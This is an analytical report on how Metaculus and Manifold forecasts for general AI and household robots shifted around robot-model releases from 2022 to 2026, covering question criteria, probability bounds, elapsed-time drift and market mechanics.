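The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks included a question that would have made a cleaner comparison, because it used the general-AI list but replaced the car with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* therefore ranks it as harder than the weak-AI question and easier than the general-AI question. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that the tournament used the same definition as Metaculus, but the tournament's criteria were different.

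The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 2060 for the easier list in October 2022, while the Metaculus crowd gave 2040 for the harder one. The superforecasters were much more sceptical about AI, so comparing the two dates doesn't show how much the car mattered. If the same people had answered both versions, the gap between their dates would have shown this roughly.

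### Too strict or too easy?

80,000 Hours argues that the general-AI definition is too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI. A system could do remote office work or speed up scientific research and still not meet the definition because it can't build the model car. Anyone using the forecast to plan for AI's effects on office jobs could therefore expect those effects later than they actually arrive.

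The model-car requirement is a good reason not to treat the question as a forecast of AI's economic impact. It's less of a problem for readers interested in robots. People do a great deal of work with their hands, so a definition of general AI that ignored manual work would also be incomplete.

The same review calls the definition too lenient in other ways, since it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. Making the robot condition harder wouldn't add either requirement.

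The main reason given for calling the robot condition too easy is that one successful demonstration is enough. The criteria don't limit time, attempts or ruined kits. If a robot has a 10% chance of finishing the car on each attempt, its developers have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and they can publish only the video of a successful one.

However, finishing even once is harder than it sounds. Suppose the robot has to fit 450 parts, each with the same independent chance of success, and one mistake ruins the build:

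| Success rate per part | Chance of finishing the car |
|---|---|
| 98% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 99.9% | 64% |

A robot at 98% would almost certainly never produce a good video, however many times its developers tried. The true requirement is lower than the table suggests because real robots can recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a screw, though they can't easily recover from others, such as cutting a lead too short. One complete build would therefore be good evidence that a robot is reliable on this kit, but much weaker evidence of its reliability on other kits.

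A team could also get around the question's intent by scanning every part in advance, programming rules for which shapes fit together, and building special grippers. The words "general robotic capabilities" and the requirement for one unified system are meant to exclude a machine built this way, but someone would have to examine how the machine works to apply them.

The condition could also turn out too strict because a robot that builds hobby kits has little commercial value, so a capable developer may never make one. The developers' statement and the committee vote partly make up for this. They also mean that the question could resolve on people's judgment of what a robot could do, even if no robot has assembled the model Ferrari.

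On April 19, 2026, traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that it is. The market had only seven traders, and it resolves mainly on whether its creator thinks it absurd to call the system that meets Metaculus's criteria AGI (artificial general intelligence). The creator's rough standard is whether any fundamental limitation stops the system from doing things like running a company or developing new medicines. The price is weak evidence about the definition as a whole and even weaker evidence about the model-car requirement.

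### When robot news should move the forecast

Since one system must meet every condition, the forecast depends most on whichever condition looks least likely. Suppose forecasters give a 90% chance that a system will meet the other three conditions by 2030, and a 50% chance that it will meet the robot condition. The chance of both can't be higher than 50%. It also can't be lower than 40%, because the two kinds of failure have chances of 10% and 50%, which add up to 60% even if they never happen together. In general, for chances a and b:

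a + b − 1 ≤ chance of both ≤ the smaller of a and b

(The lower limit is zero if a + b is less than 1.)

If a new robot model raises the chance of meeting the robot condition from 50% to 70%, the chance of meeting all the conditions must then be between 60% and 70%. The forecast should therefore rise by at least 10 points.

With the figures reversed, the joint chance starts in the same range but has very little room to rise:

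| Other three conditions | Robot condition | Joint chance | Joint chance if the robot condition were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 40–50% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 40–50% | 50% |

In the second case, even a public demonstration of a robot building the Ferrari would add at most 10 points. It might add nothing if forecasters already believed that any system able to pass the other tests could also build the car.

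The first case looked closer to the truth in February 2025, when Ånestrand judged that AI was furthest from meeting the robot and programming conditions. But coding skills were already improving very fast while robotics lagged, so the car seemed likely to be the last measurable condition to be met. A year later, 80,000 Hours still described robotics as lagging.

The Turing test could still delay the question's resolution. Companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests and to say that they are AI, and either behavior would reveal the machine within minutes. Someone would have to set up a system to pose as a human for two hours, and companies have little reason to do so. If forecasters don't expect such a system until the mid-2030s, progress in robotics before then shouldn't change their median much.

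All of this assumes that forecasters have read the conditions. In the 2020 discussion under Linch's post, one commenter doubted that many had read the fine print of what is now the weak-AI question, while Pfau suspected that most Metaculus users were used to checking it. Someone who reads "general AI" in the title but not the requirement to assemble a model Ferrari has no reason to change their forecast when a robot learns to use a screwdriver.

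## The general-AI forecast around each release

In the year or so before RT-2 came out, the Metaculus median date for the first general AI system moved earlier by almost 26 years. Since then, every dated copy of the question has shown a median between April 2030 and June 2033. The largest shift toward a later date within that range came in the months after Gemini Robotics and π0.5, while robots were getting visibly better with their hands.

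### The fall before RT-2

The median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave a median of October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year earlier. The October 2031 figure predates RT-2, released on July 28, 2023, by at least ten days, because the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted the article's opening paragraphs on July 18.

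Hadshar gives the Metaculus crowd's forecast in October 2022 as 2040. On March 24, 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put general AI about ten years away, or around 2033. If all these figures are right, the forecast had already fallen by about 17 of the 26 years by October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Decoder wrote that advances in language models were probably the main reason.

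It may also have had little to do with the model car. The Decoder reported that the system must be able to "assemble a car", without mentioning that the car is a 1:8 scale model.

After that fall, the median was only eight years away, so a robot release could not have brought it forward by as much again. Even a release that convinced everyone general AI would arrive the next day could have moved it by at most eight years.

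The forecasts are better evidence of what people believed than of what will happen. Commenting on Leong's post, Vasco Grilo quoted Metaculus's accuracy figures for AI questions. A year before those questions resolved, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. That average covers only 13 questions, and none of them would have run for as long as the general-AI question.

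### The dated record

The table lists every value of the general-AI question with a usable date from mid-2022 onwards, except the two rough ones above. "Years away" is the time from the date of the copy to the median date. Where a date gives only the month, the calculation uses the middle of that month. If forecasters assumed a constant yearly chance and learned nothing new, "years away" would stay the same.

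| Date of copy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Years away | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | – | Mid-2057 | – | 35 | – |
| By July 18, 2023 | – | Oct 2031 | – | 8.2 | – |
| Dec 22, 2024 | Jul 2027 | Jan 2032 | Apr 2043 | 7.0 | 1,437 |
| Feb 22, 2025 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 | 5.1 | 1,499 |
| Aug 9, 2025 | Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 | 6.9 | 1,741 |
| Oct 25, 2025 | – | May 2033 | – | 7.6 | – |
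| Oct 30, 2025 | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 7.6 | about 1,800 |
| Feb 26, 2026 | – | Apr 2033 | – | 7.1 | – |
| Mar 15, 2026 | – | Sep 2032 | – | 6.5 | about 1,800 |
| Mar 31, 2026 | – | Aug 2032 | – | 6.4 | – |
| Jun 20, 2026 | Mar 2029 | Feb 2033 | Jun 2041 | 6.7 | about 1,900 |
| Jul 26 or Oct 26, 2026 | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | 4.3 or 4.0 | about 1,900 |

The March 15 value comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which stores a copy of the page. According to its summary, community predictions have historically shifted earlier as AI advanced. That was true up to 2023, but the median moved later during 2025.

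The next table lists each release with the nearest copies before and after it. Some releases share a row because the record has no value between them.

| Release | Copies compared | Time between copies | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, π0 | Jul 2023, Dec 2024 | 17 months | – | 3 months later | – |
| Helix, Gemini Robotics, π0.5 | Feb 2025, Aug 2025 | 5.5 months | 14 months later | 27 months later | 44 months later |
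| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Aug 2025, Oct 30, 2025 | under 3 months | 11 months later | 11 months later | 42 months later |
| π*0.6 | Oct 30, 2025, Feb 2026 | 4 months | – | 2 months earlier | – |
| π0.7, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Mar 31, 2026, Jun 2026 | under 3 months | – | 6 months later | – |

Helix came out on February 20, 2025, two days before the February copy. That is very little time for a crowd this size to respond, so the table lists that copy as the last one before Helix.

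### RT-2 and π0

The record is weakest for the 17 months from July 2023 to December 2024. The median moved only three months later, from October 2031 to January 2032. If forecasters had assumed a constant yearly chance of general AI arriving, it would have moved 17 months later. The crowd therefore seems to have become somewhat more hopeful, but the record doesn't show when. The median could have moved to a much earlier date after RT-2 and then back, or it could have stayed the same until π0.

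The date of the December value is also uncertain. The Metaculus page was saved by December 22, but the forecast on it may be somewhat older. π0 came out on October 31, so forecasters had at most about seven weeks to respond to it.

### The low point of February 2025

Over the next two months, the median moved 21 months earlier, to April 4, 2030, in Metaculus's February 22 copy. The upper quartile moved five years earlier. The release table lists only one robot model from those two months, Helix, which was released two days before that copy.

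Because of this low point, the change over 2025 looks very different depending on where the chart starts. By February 2026 the median was April 2033, three years later than in February 2025 but only 15 months later than in December 2024. Fourteen months had passed since December 2024, so the median was still about seven years away. A reader who starts the chart in February 2025 will think the crowd lost faith during the year of Gemini Robotics, but will see almost no change in the expected wait if they start two months earlier.

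In February 2026, 80,000 Hours said that the lower quartile and the median had each moved two years later over the previous year. That shift falls between the two readings, and the choice of starting month probably explains the difference.

### Gemini Robotics and π0.5

Gemini Robotics came out in March 2025 and π0.5 in April. Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI was July 2032 on August 9 and had moved to June 2033 by October 30. The October forecast was 38 months later than the median from a little over eight months earlier.

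If general AI had a constant yearly chance of arriving, elapsed time alone would account for about eight months of this shift. The drift should be larger than that, because the crowd's February curve put a lot of probability on the near future and then flattened out.

In February 2025, the crowd gave a 25% chance that the event would happen within 20 months, by October 2026. Spread evenly, that probability comes to about 10% for the period from February 22 to October 30, 2025. Once that period had passed without the event, the new median should have been the old 55th-percentile date.

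Only the quartiles are available, so the date of that 55th percentile has to be estimated. The February curve rises from 25% to 50% over three and a half years, and from 50% to 75% over eight. The extra five points take about 9 months at the faster rate and about 20 at the slower rate, and the true figure is probably in between.

Drift therefore explains roughly a quarter to a half of the slip. The rest, at least a year and a half, is a real shift towards later dates. It happened in the same months that robots learned to fold origami and tidy unfamiliar bedrooms.

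The lower quartile also moved later, by two years between February and October, so the crowd's doubts extended to the early dates as well.

### Later releases and ordinary noise

The median forecast slipped by 11 months between August 9 and October 30, 2025, around the release of Gemini Robotics 1.5. It then came forward by two months around the release of π*0.6.

The median can move a lot even when nobody releases a robot model. Between February 26 and March 15, 2026, it moved seven months earlier, with no release from the table near those dates. It also moved from May to June 2033 in the last five days covered by the October copies. The two-month change around π*0.6 and the six-month shift later across π0.7 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in April 2026 are both within this range of movement.

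That move to a later date is still a little surprising, given how broad π0.7's advances were. If many forecasters had been waiting for such a model, the median should have moved earlier. In Metaculus's June 20 copy, the median was February 2033, about where it had been in the winter.

### The drop in the second half of 2026

The most recent forecast, from a list of AGI questions on Metaculus, is November 8, 2030. That is 27 months earlier than the June forecast and reverses most of the shift to later dates in 2025. The lower quartile moved a year earlier and the upper quartile almost five years earlier.

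One record dates this copy to July 26, 2026 and another to October 26, and the page has clues for both dates. The lower quartile for the weak-AI question is September 23, 2026, which fits July better. If the copy is from October, forecasters were giving a 25% chance that the event had happened more than a month earlier, although the question was still open. That's possible, since old forecasts still count in the crowd's estimate and some people may think an existing system already qualifies.

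The comment count fits October better. The weak-AI question gained 52 comments in the eight months before June 20 and 65 more by the time of this copy. That would have taken a sudden rush of interest if the copy was made five weeks after June 20, but only a moderate increase if it was made four months after.

If the date is July, the forecast dropped before language models took the top places in robot rankings in the autumn. If it's October, forecasters could have seen some of those results. Either way, the drop came at least two months after the last robot model in the release table, π0.7 or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, and it does not appear in the copy from June 20.

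The median forecast date is now 11 months earlier than its last value before RT-2, which was recorded at least three years ago. The time remaining until that date has roughly halved, from 8.2 years to about 4.

### Changes in the crowd and the scale

Some of the forecast's movement in 2025 may have come from new people joining rather than from existing forecasters changing their minds. The general-AI question had 1,499 forecasters in February, 1,741 in August and about 1,800 by the end of October.

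Newer forecasts carry much more weight, so 242 people can strongly affect the median. If they had been the last 242 people to enter a forecast before August 9, they would have carried about 95% of the total weight. Their actual share was lower because some long-standing forecasters must have updated too, but the February and August medians may still largely reflect different people.

80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. If the newcomers were closer to the general public, they might have predicted later dates. This is only a possibility, because the totals don't show who joined or what they predicted.

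Metaculus also shortened the question's scale. In February and August 2025 the scale ran to the end of 2199, with 1.7% and then 1.4% of the probability beyond it. By March 15, 2026 it ended in 2079, and the closing date had moved to 2080. This shouldn't have changed the median much by itself, but forecasters who redraw their curves on a scale of 60 years instead of 180 may draw them differently, especially at the late end. The new scale could partly explain why the upper quartile moved from June 2045 to June 2041 between October 2025 and June 2026, while the median moved by only four months.

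Manifold users have been forecasting the same event in the market that copies the Metaculus criteria. Their expected year was 2036.04 in April 2025 and 2036.38 in April 2026, about four months later. An expected year is an average, which a few very late dates can pull upwards, so it isn't comparable with the Metaculus median. The change over time may not be informative either, because both copies show the same small count of 23, probably the number of traders, and the market may have had little trading.

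### The gap between the two AI questions

If forecasters think robots are catching up with the rest of AI, the general-AI median should move closer to the median of the weak-AI question, which has no robot condition.

Some of the copies in this comparison are weeks apart. The weak-AI value for late 2024 is from November 23, when it appeared in a list of similar questions beside another Metaculus question, casens's *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. The value for early 2025 is from a Metaculus copy stored on either December 21, 2024 or January 28, 2025.

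| Period | Weak-AI median | General-AI median | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Oct 2042 | Mid-2057 | 14.7 |
| July 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | 5.7 |
| Late 2024 | Oct 2, 2027 | Jan 2032 | 4.2 |
| Early 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | Apr 2030 | 3.3 |
| August 2025 | Apr 19, 2027 | Jul 2032 | 5.2 |
| October 30, 2025 | Oct 17, 2027 | Jun 2033 | 5.7 |
| February 26, 2026 | Feb 20, 2028 | Apr 2033 | 5.1 |
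| March 31, 2026 | Feb 27, 2028 | Aug 2032 | 4.5 |
| June 20, 2026 | Jun 23, 2028 | Feb 2033 | 4.6 |
| July 26 or October 26, 2026 | Sep 3, 2027 | Nov 2030 | 3.2 |

On October 25, 2025, five days before that autumn's second copy, the medians were September 2027 and May 2033, again about 5.7 years apart.

The gap shrank by about a year and a half across the releases of RT-2 and π0. This is the only period in which the comparison suggests growing confidence in robots, and the evidence is weak because the weak-AI median then dropped by almost ten months, possibly before December 21. If it dropped before then, the gap in late December was about 5.1 years and had hardly shrunk.

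Over the Gemini Robotics and π0.5 releases, the gap between the weak-AI and general-AI medians grew from 3.3 to 5.2 years. The general-AI median slipped by 27 months, while the weak-AI median slipped by only about four months. The weak-AI median was May 2, 2027 on July 18 and April 19, 2027 on August 31. A general loss of confidence in AI therefore doesn't fully explain the general-AI slip, and something specific to that question must have contributed.

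That could reflect doubts about robots, but forecasters might also have reconsidered the programming test or the stricter Turing test. The general-AI question gained 242 forecasters between February and August, while the weak-AI question gained about 120 over a slightly longer period. The gap can also change for reasons specific to the weak-AI question. If forecasters decided that nobody would bother to test a system on Montezuma's Revenge, the weak-AI median would move later and the gap would shrink, even without any news about robots.

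Individual forecasters also pushed back their dates for advanced AI in 2025, using a definition that excludes robots. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares people who have published at least two dated forecasts of when AI could do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Dario Amodei and Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later that year, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The Metaculus median for general AI also moved earlier that winter, from April 2033 to August 2032, but the weak-AI median didn't.

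The gap has another weakness as a measure of robotics. Suppose forecasters decide that all AI progress will be twice as fast as they thought. An event two years away is now one year away, and an event six years away is now three. The gap has shrunk from four years to two, even though robots are no closer to catching up.

In June 2026, the weak-AI median was 2.0 years away and the general-AI median was 6.7 years away. If the latest copy is from July, the weak-AI median had fallen to 1.1 years. If the general-AI median had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have been 3.7 years away, and the gap between the two would have been 2.6 years instead of the actual 3.2. If the copy is from October, the same calculation gives an expected gap of 2.0 years, even further below the actual one. The gap was the smallest on record, but faster progress in AI as a whole would have shrunk it further.

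## Forecasts for household robots

Manifold's household-robot market depends more directly on robots than the general-AI question does, because it doesn't require the machine to pass exams or pose as a human. The market's price fell from 67% to 49% during 2025. Elapsed time probably explains less than half of the fall, so traders also became more pessimistic. But the price had been around 50% in the summer of 2024, and the fall mostly reversed a rise in autumn 2024.

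### What the robot has to do

Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the general-AI question, set the criteria for Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*. Someone, anywhere in the world, must develop the robot before January 1, 2030, and there must be credible public evidence that it can:

- get around a variety of homes, including ones with several floors, pets and fragile objects
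- do at least five complete chores
- adapt to a household's routines, instructions and gestures
- work safely and reliably, with results at least as good as most people's

The robot is allowed to take up to five times as long as an average person. When it has full instructions, it must fail no more than 5% of the time. A failure is any error that a person would have to fix.

The 5% limit is strict because it applies to whole chores. The criteria describe laundry as sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting away. If these six steps succeed independently and at the same rate, each must succeed at least 99.1% of the time for the robot to finish the laundry 95% of the time. At 80% per step, the top of the range that π0.7's developers gave for unfamiliar tasks, it would finish about one load in four.

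The criteria don't make clear what counts as one chore. They list six groups (cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, houseplants and pets), each containing several jobs. If a "complete chore" is a whole group, the robot must master five of the six, but if it's a single job, vacuuming, mopping, dusting, folding clothes and loading a dishwasher might be enough. The phrase "comprehensive range" of chores, also in the criteria, favours the stricter reading. Traders seem to read it that way too, since they have argued about how close a robot that can't iron is to doing laundry.

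The requirement to handle multiple floors could exclude some capable machines. The robots that tidied unfamiliar homes using π0.5 had wheels, which are poorly suited to stairs. One trader thought the market should resolve YES even if a robot could not handle multiple floors. Another expected robots to find stairs easier than washing dishes.

Finally, there must be independent reviews, testimonials or good case studies from real homes, with very satisfied users. A promotional video wouldn't be enough. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 5% of the time, a tester would have to watch it complete 59 chores in a row. Barnett decides the outcome, possibly after consulting experts, and may accept less rigorous evidence.

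The model-kit requirement in the general-AI question is much easier to meet in most of these respects:

| | Household-robot market | Model-kit requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | At most 5% failures | One satisfactory build |
| Time limit | Five times the human average | None |
| Place | A variety of real homes | Anywhere |
| Evidence | Independent reports from homes | A demonstration or a developers' statement |

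A robot that completed nine chores out of ten would miss the household standard, which allows a failure rate of only 5%. However, the kit requires finer hand movements than the chores do.

The household market's criteria also don't mention a price, and one trader pointed out that the robot doesn't have to be on sale to the public. A very expensive robot lent to a few families might meet the criteria.

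### The price in 2024 and 2025

None of the dated copies shows when the market opened. In an older comment, a trader wrote that it would close in a bit over seven years, which suggests that it was open by around the start of 2023, some months before RT-2. But the record has no price from 2023, so it can't show whether RT-2 affected the price. Another early commenter thought that most people were betting NO and that a single enthusiastic trader was holding the price up.

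The earliest evidence of the price is from the summer of 2024. People were trading at 49% and 50% around the time Figure announced its second humanoid in August, and someone remarked that the price had been almost constant at 50%. Someone wrote in a later comment, before mid-January 2025, that the price had gone from 40% to 60% since August. These accounts disagree about the starting point, but under either one the price rose by at least 17 points to reach 67% on January 17, 2025.

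There are four dated copies from then on. The "no-news price" in the table is what 67% would have become just from time passing, if traders assumed a constant yearly chance. The next column gives the yearly chance implied by the actual price.

| Date of copy | Price | No-news price | Implied yearly chance | Traders | Releases since the previous price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 17, 2025 | 67% | 67% | 20% | 560 | π0 |
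| Jul 12, 2025 | 52% | 63% | 15% | 599 | Helix, Gemini Robotics, π0.5 |
| Nov 24, 2025 | 53% | 60% | 17% | 636 | Gemini Robotics 1.5, perhaps π*0.6 |
| Dec 16, 2025 | 49% | 59.5% | 15% | 640 | π*0.6, if not before Nov 24 |

The price may not have fallen smoothly in the first half of 2025. In a comment stored in November, a trader was still discussing a price of 60% and estimated that about four and a half years remained. That would date the comment to around the middle of 2025, so the price could have dropped eight points within weeks, or fallen earlier and risen again.

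The record also has no market price from 2026, so it doesn't show how traders reacted to π0.7 or to the rise of language models in robot rankings that autumn. They may well have become more hopeful. The forecast on a related Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% on July 21, 2026. But that question is about cheap robots that learn from video, and such a robot could be on sale for years before it was reliable enough to meet the criteria of Barnett's market.

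### How much of the fall was elapsed time

On January 17, 2025, the deadline was 1,810 days away. By December 16, it was 1,477 days away. With a constant yearly chance and no news, the price should have gone from 67% to:

1 − (1 − 0.67)^(1,477/1,810) = 59.5%

The actual price was 49%. Of the 18 points lost, about 7.5 are elapsed-time drift and about 10.5 are a real change of view.

Nearly all of that change happened before mid-July. The same calculation, starting from July's 52%, gives 48.5% for December 16, almost exactly the actual price. So traders lost confidence during the half-year in which Helix, Gemini Robotics and π0.5 came out, then held roughly the same view for the next five months. They may have been slightly more hopeful in November, when the price was four points above where it would have been with no news since July.

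The general-AI median also moved later between February and August 2025. The two forecasts come from different sites and have very different criteria, so the movement in both is better evidence of a shift in opinion than either forecast alone. They aren't fully independent, because many people who follow AI forecasts read both sites.

The split between drift and revision depends on how traders expected the chance of success to change from year to year:

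| Expected yearly chance | No-news price on Dec 16 | Drift | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59.5% | 7.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Rising steadily from zero | 65.7% | 1.3 points | 16.7 points |
| Falling steadily to zero by 2030 | 52.2% | 14.8 points | 3.2 points |

Traders became more pessimistic in all three cases. Most people who bet on household robots probably expect the technology to keep improving, which most closely matches the second row. If so, 10.5 points is an underestimate.

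The starting date matters even more. If the price was 50% in early August 2024, elapsed time alone would have lowered it to about 40% by December 2025. The actual price was 49%, so traders had become more optimistic over those 16 months. The market therefore shows optimism rising since π0 but falling since January 2025, and the January price looks like a peak.

Some of the smaller movements may be noise. The July copy appears to list 13,000 mana of liquidity. With that much liquidity and no limit orders, a single NO bet of 1,000 mana, the amount Manifold offers new users to start trading, would lower the price from 53% to 49%. That equals the entire fall between November 24 and December 16.

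The 15-point fall between January and July is harder to dismiss. The market's total trading volume grew by about 130,000 mana over those months, so traders who disagreed had many chances to push the price back up. Still, about 3,400 mana of NO bets would have been enough to cause a fall of that size in the same pool.

Limit orders can also keep a price from moving. In the December copy, a trader who called the price a bargain had just offered to buy 10,000 mana of YES at 46%. While that offer stood, other traders would have had to bet about 11,700 mana on NO to push the price below 46%. Bad news about robots might therefore have barely lowered the price.

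### Metaculus expects a longer wait

The median forecast on Metaculus for "When will a reliable and general household robot be developed?" was August 2032, with quartiles of April 24, 2029 and June 2038, from 53 forecasters. These figures come from a list beside an unrelated Metaculus question about changing diapers, *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024). One record dates the copy of that page to October 24, 2025 and another to November 17.

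The crowd's forecast dates imply about a 30% chance before 2030, assuming the probability between the lower quartile and the median is spread evenly. Manifold's price on November 24 was 53%.

The two sites therefore disagreed by more than 20 percentage points. If the yearly chance is constant, Manifold's 53% by the deadline implies a median of about September 2029, almost three years before the Metaculus median.

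Different criteria could explain part of the gap. The list gives the Metaculus question's title but not its criteria, and a stricter rule, such as one requiring public sale, would push its date later. The groups of forecasters also differ, and the Metaculus group is small. About seven new forecasts would move its median substantially, by the rule of thumb for Metaculus's community prediction.

A trader who trusted the Metaculus forecast could have tried to profit from the gap. In November 2025, a NO share that would pay 100 mana if the market resolved NO cost about 47 mana. If the true chance of YES was 30%, the expected payout was 70 mana, a gain of nearly 50%. But the payout might not come until 2030, so the expected return was only about 10% a year, and the gap could last for years.

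There is only one dated value for the Metaculus household question, so there is no way to tell whether the crowd's forecast moved towards Manifold's or away from it. The crowd was uncertain, with about nine years between the quartiles.

### How many robots people will buy

Metaculus has also asked how many humanoid robots will be sold worldwide for domestic tasks before 2031. Both versions of the question opened on October 30, 2024, a day before π0 came out.

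The first version, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), closed after three weeks. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of 4.7 million units, with quartiles of 1.61 million and 11.3 million. The second version stays open until the end of 2029. On October 22, 2025, its estimate was 3.47 million, from 23 forecasters.

That looks like a fall of about 25% in a year, but it's weak evidence that forecasters changed their minds. The two versions may have had different forecasters, and the new figure is well inside the old quartiles. With so few forecasters, four or five people could account for the difference. The household-robot market did move in the same direction over most of that year.

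Both estimates look high compared with a Bank of America projection. The bank expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 (Fortune, 2026). If shipments grow at a steady rate, they would total about 2.4 million over those five years. That total includes factory and warehouse robots, while the Metaculus figure covers only domestic robots.

The Metaculus crowd expected about 40% more humanoids in homes alone than the bank expects for all uses combined. The crowd's lower quartile from 2024 was two-thirds of the bank's total. The bank could be too cautious, and its projection is a sales forecast rather than a scored prediction. But the 23 forecasters chose to answer a question about household humanoids, so they may be unusually keen on them.

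Sales are a poor measure of a robot's ability. Families could buy millions of robots that still need help, or a very good robot could sell slowly because its maker can't build enough of them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider a future in which humanoids can do most manual work and demand for them is almost unlimited. Even then, they point out, factories and parts suppliers would have to grow before production could meet that demand. A new robot model can quickly make a machine more useful, but it doesn't add the factory capacity needed to build more of them.

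The most recent household forecast comes from a Metaculus question about whether robots will spread widely through US homes before 2033. Forecasters predict how many conditions the robots will have met by then. On December 5, 2026, the forecast was 3.77, based on 18 forecasters, according to *Questions by exmateriae*, a profile page listing an experienced Metaculus forecaster's questions.

The page doesn't list the conditions or their total number. A forecast of 3.77 would be very optimistic if the maximum were four and rather pessimistic if it were ten. A single dated value also can't show a change over 2026, but it could become a baseline for future releases.

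The same page lists a forecast of August 2032 for general-purpose robots that can build a small house on their own. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave the same month for a household robot. Building a house is presumably harder than keeping one clean, so expectations may have risen during 2026. But only 16 people had answered the house-building question, and they may not have answered the household-robot question.

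### Markets with early deadlines

Forecasts for 2030 and beyond can't yet be scored, so markets with earlier deadlines are the only way to check how well these crowds judge household robots. In one Manifold market, traders bet on whether a consumer robot that could wash dishes and do other chores would be on sale, at any price, by the end of 2025.

The Manifold market seems to have resolved by February 7, 2026, when the site was listing its most successful traders. The outcome was almost certainly NO. Commenters looking for a qualifying robot found only Digit, which works in warehouses and factories, and NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X that could be ordered but was not due for delivery until 2026. The deep-learning researcher who had spelled out the criteria admitted betting on YES.

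The copy doesn't include the market's earlier prices, so it isn't possible to say whether the crowd as a whole was too optimistic. The market was also tiny, and its top trader made 152 mana.

In another market, Manifold's *1X NEO humanoid robot ships to first consumer homes*, traders bet on whether 1X would deliver a NEO to at least one customer's home by June 30, 2026. The probability was 9% on April 19, but only five people had traded and the pool was about 100 mana, so a single bet could have moved it a long way. The April copy of the market page predates the deadline, so it doesn't show whether the traders were right.

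NEO is also on sale, but it is far from the household robot in Barnett's market. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment, and notes that it still needs help with chores. Another Manifold market, *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*, requires robots to do household tasks with no human in the loop. On October 29, 2025, its creator ruled that NEO didn't qualify because people mostly operate it by remote control.

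Barnett would probably have to rule the same way. His household-robot market requires the robot to operate autonomously, and every error that needs a person's help counts towards the 5% limit. Early deliveries of NEO should therefore have little effect on the price, unless traders expect recordings from those homes to help 1X train a robot that can do the chores alone.

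## Forecasts for assembly, single chores and affordable robots

Other questions cover a single job or product, such as building with Lego, changing a diaper or buying a robot for under $20,000. Three of these are Metaculus questions that ask for a date. Each has two dated forecasts, and all three predicted dates moved later during 2025. The forecast probability for the under-$20,000 robot rose steeply between October 2025 and July 2026. Prices in real-money markets on Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, were lower at the end of summer 2026 than in spring.

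| Question | Earlier value | Later value | Forecasters or traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego building at a kindergartner's level | Sep 2026 (Dec 31, 2024) | Mar 2027 (Oct 24, 2025) | 214, then 219 |
| Changing a diaper | Jun 2040 (Dec 22, 2024) | Jul 2041 (Oct 24, 2025) | 17, then 18 |
| Humanoid that passes for a person | Feb 2050 (Mar 12, 2025) | Aug 2056 (Sep 5, 2025) | 63, then 66 |
| Robot under $20,000 before 2030 | 45% (Oct 24, 2025) | 74% (Jul 21, 2026) | 72, then 112 |
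| Optimus on sale in 2026 (Kalshi) | 20% (Feb 27, 2026) | 17% (Jun 8, 2026) | – |
| Optimus on sale in 2026 (Polymarket) | 16% (May 13, 2026) | 9% (Aug 24, 2026) | 104 in June 2026 |

The three date questions have no values from 2026, and the under-$20,000 question has none from before October 2025. The apparent shift from pessimism in 2025 to optimism in 2026 could therefore come from differences between the questions rather than a change over time, although the general-AI median moved in roughly the same way.

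The questions about diapers, building a computer (19 forecasters) and building a small house (16) have too few forecasters to show anything about robot releases. The computer and house questions also have only one dated value each. The Lego and under-$20,000 questions have enough forecasters to be worth reading, but each has a different problem.

### Lego, furniture and computers

Of the assembly questions, Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* has by far the most forecasters. On December 31, 2024, the median forecast was September 18, 2026, with quartiles of June 15, 2024 and March 24, 2030. A Metaculus list from October 24, 2025 gives a median of March 30, 2027, with quartiles of April 28, 2025 and January 7, 2030. The available record has no forecast from before RT-2, and neither source gives any criteria beyond the title's comparison with a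 kindergartner.

Over ten months, the median moved about six months later. In both copies, the lower quartile is about six months in the past, so the crowd was giving more than a 25% chance to dates that had already passed while the question was still open. Some forecasters may think that a laboratory robot has already managed it and the question hasn't been resolved yet. More probably, many of them entered a forecast long ago and never updated it.

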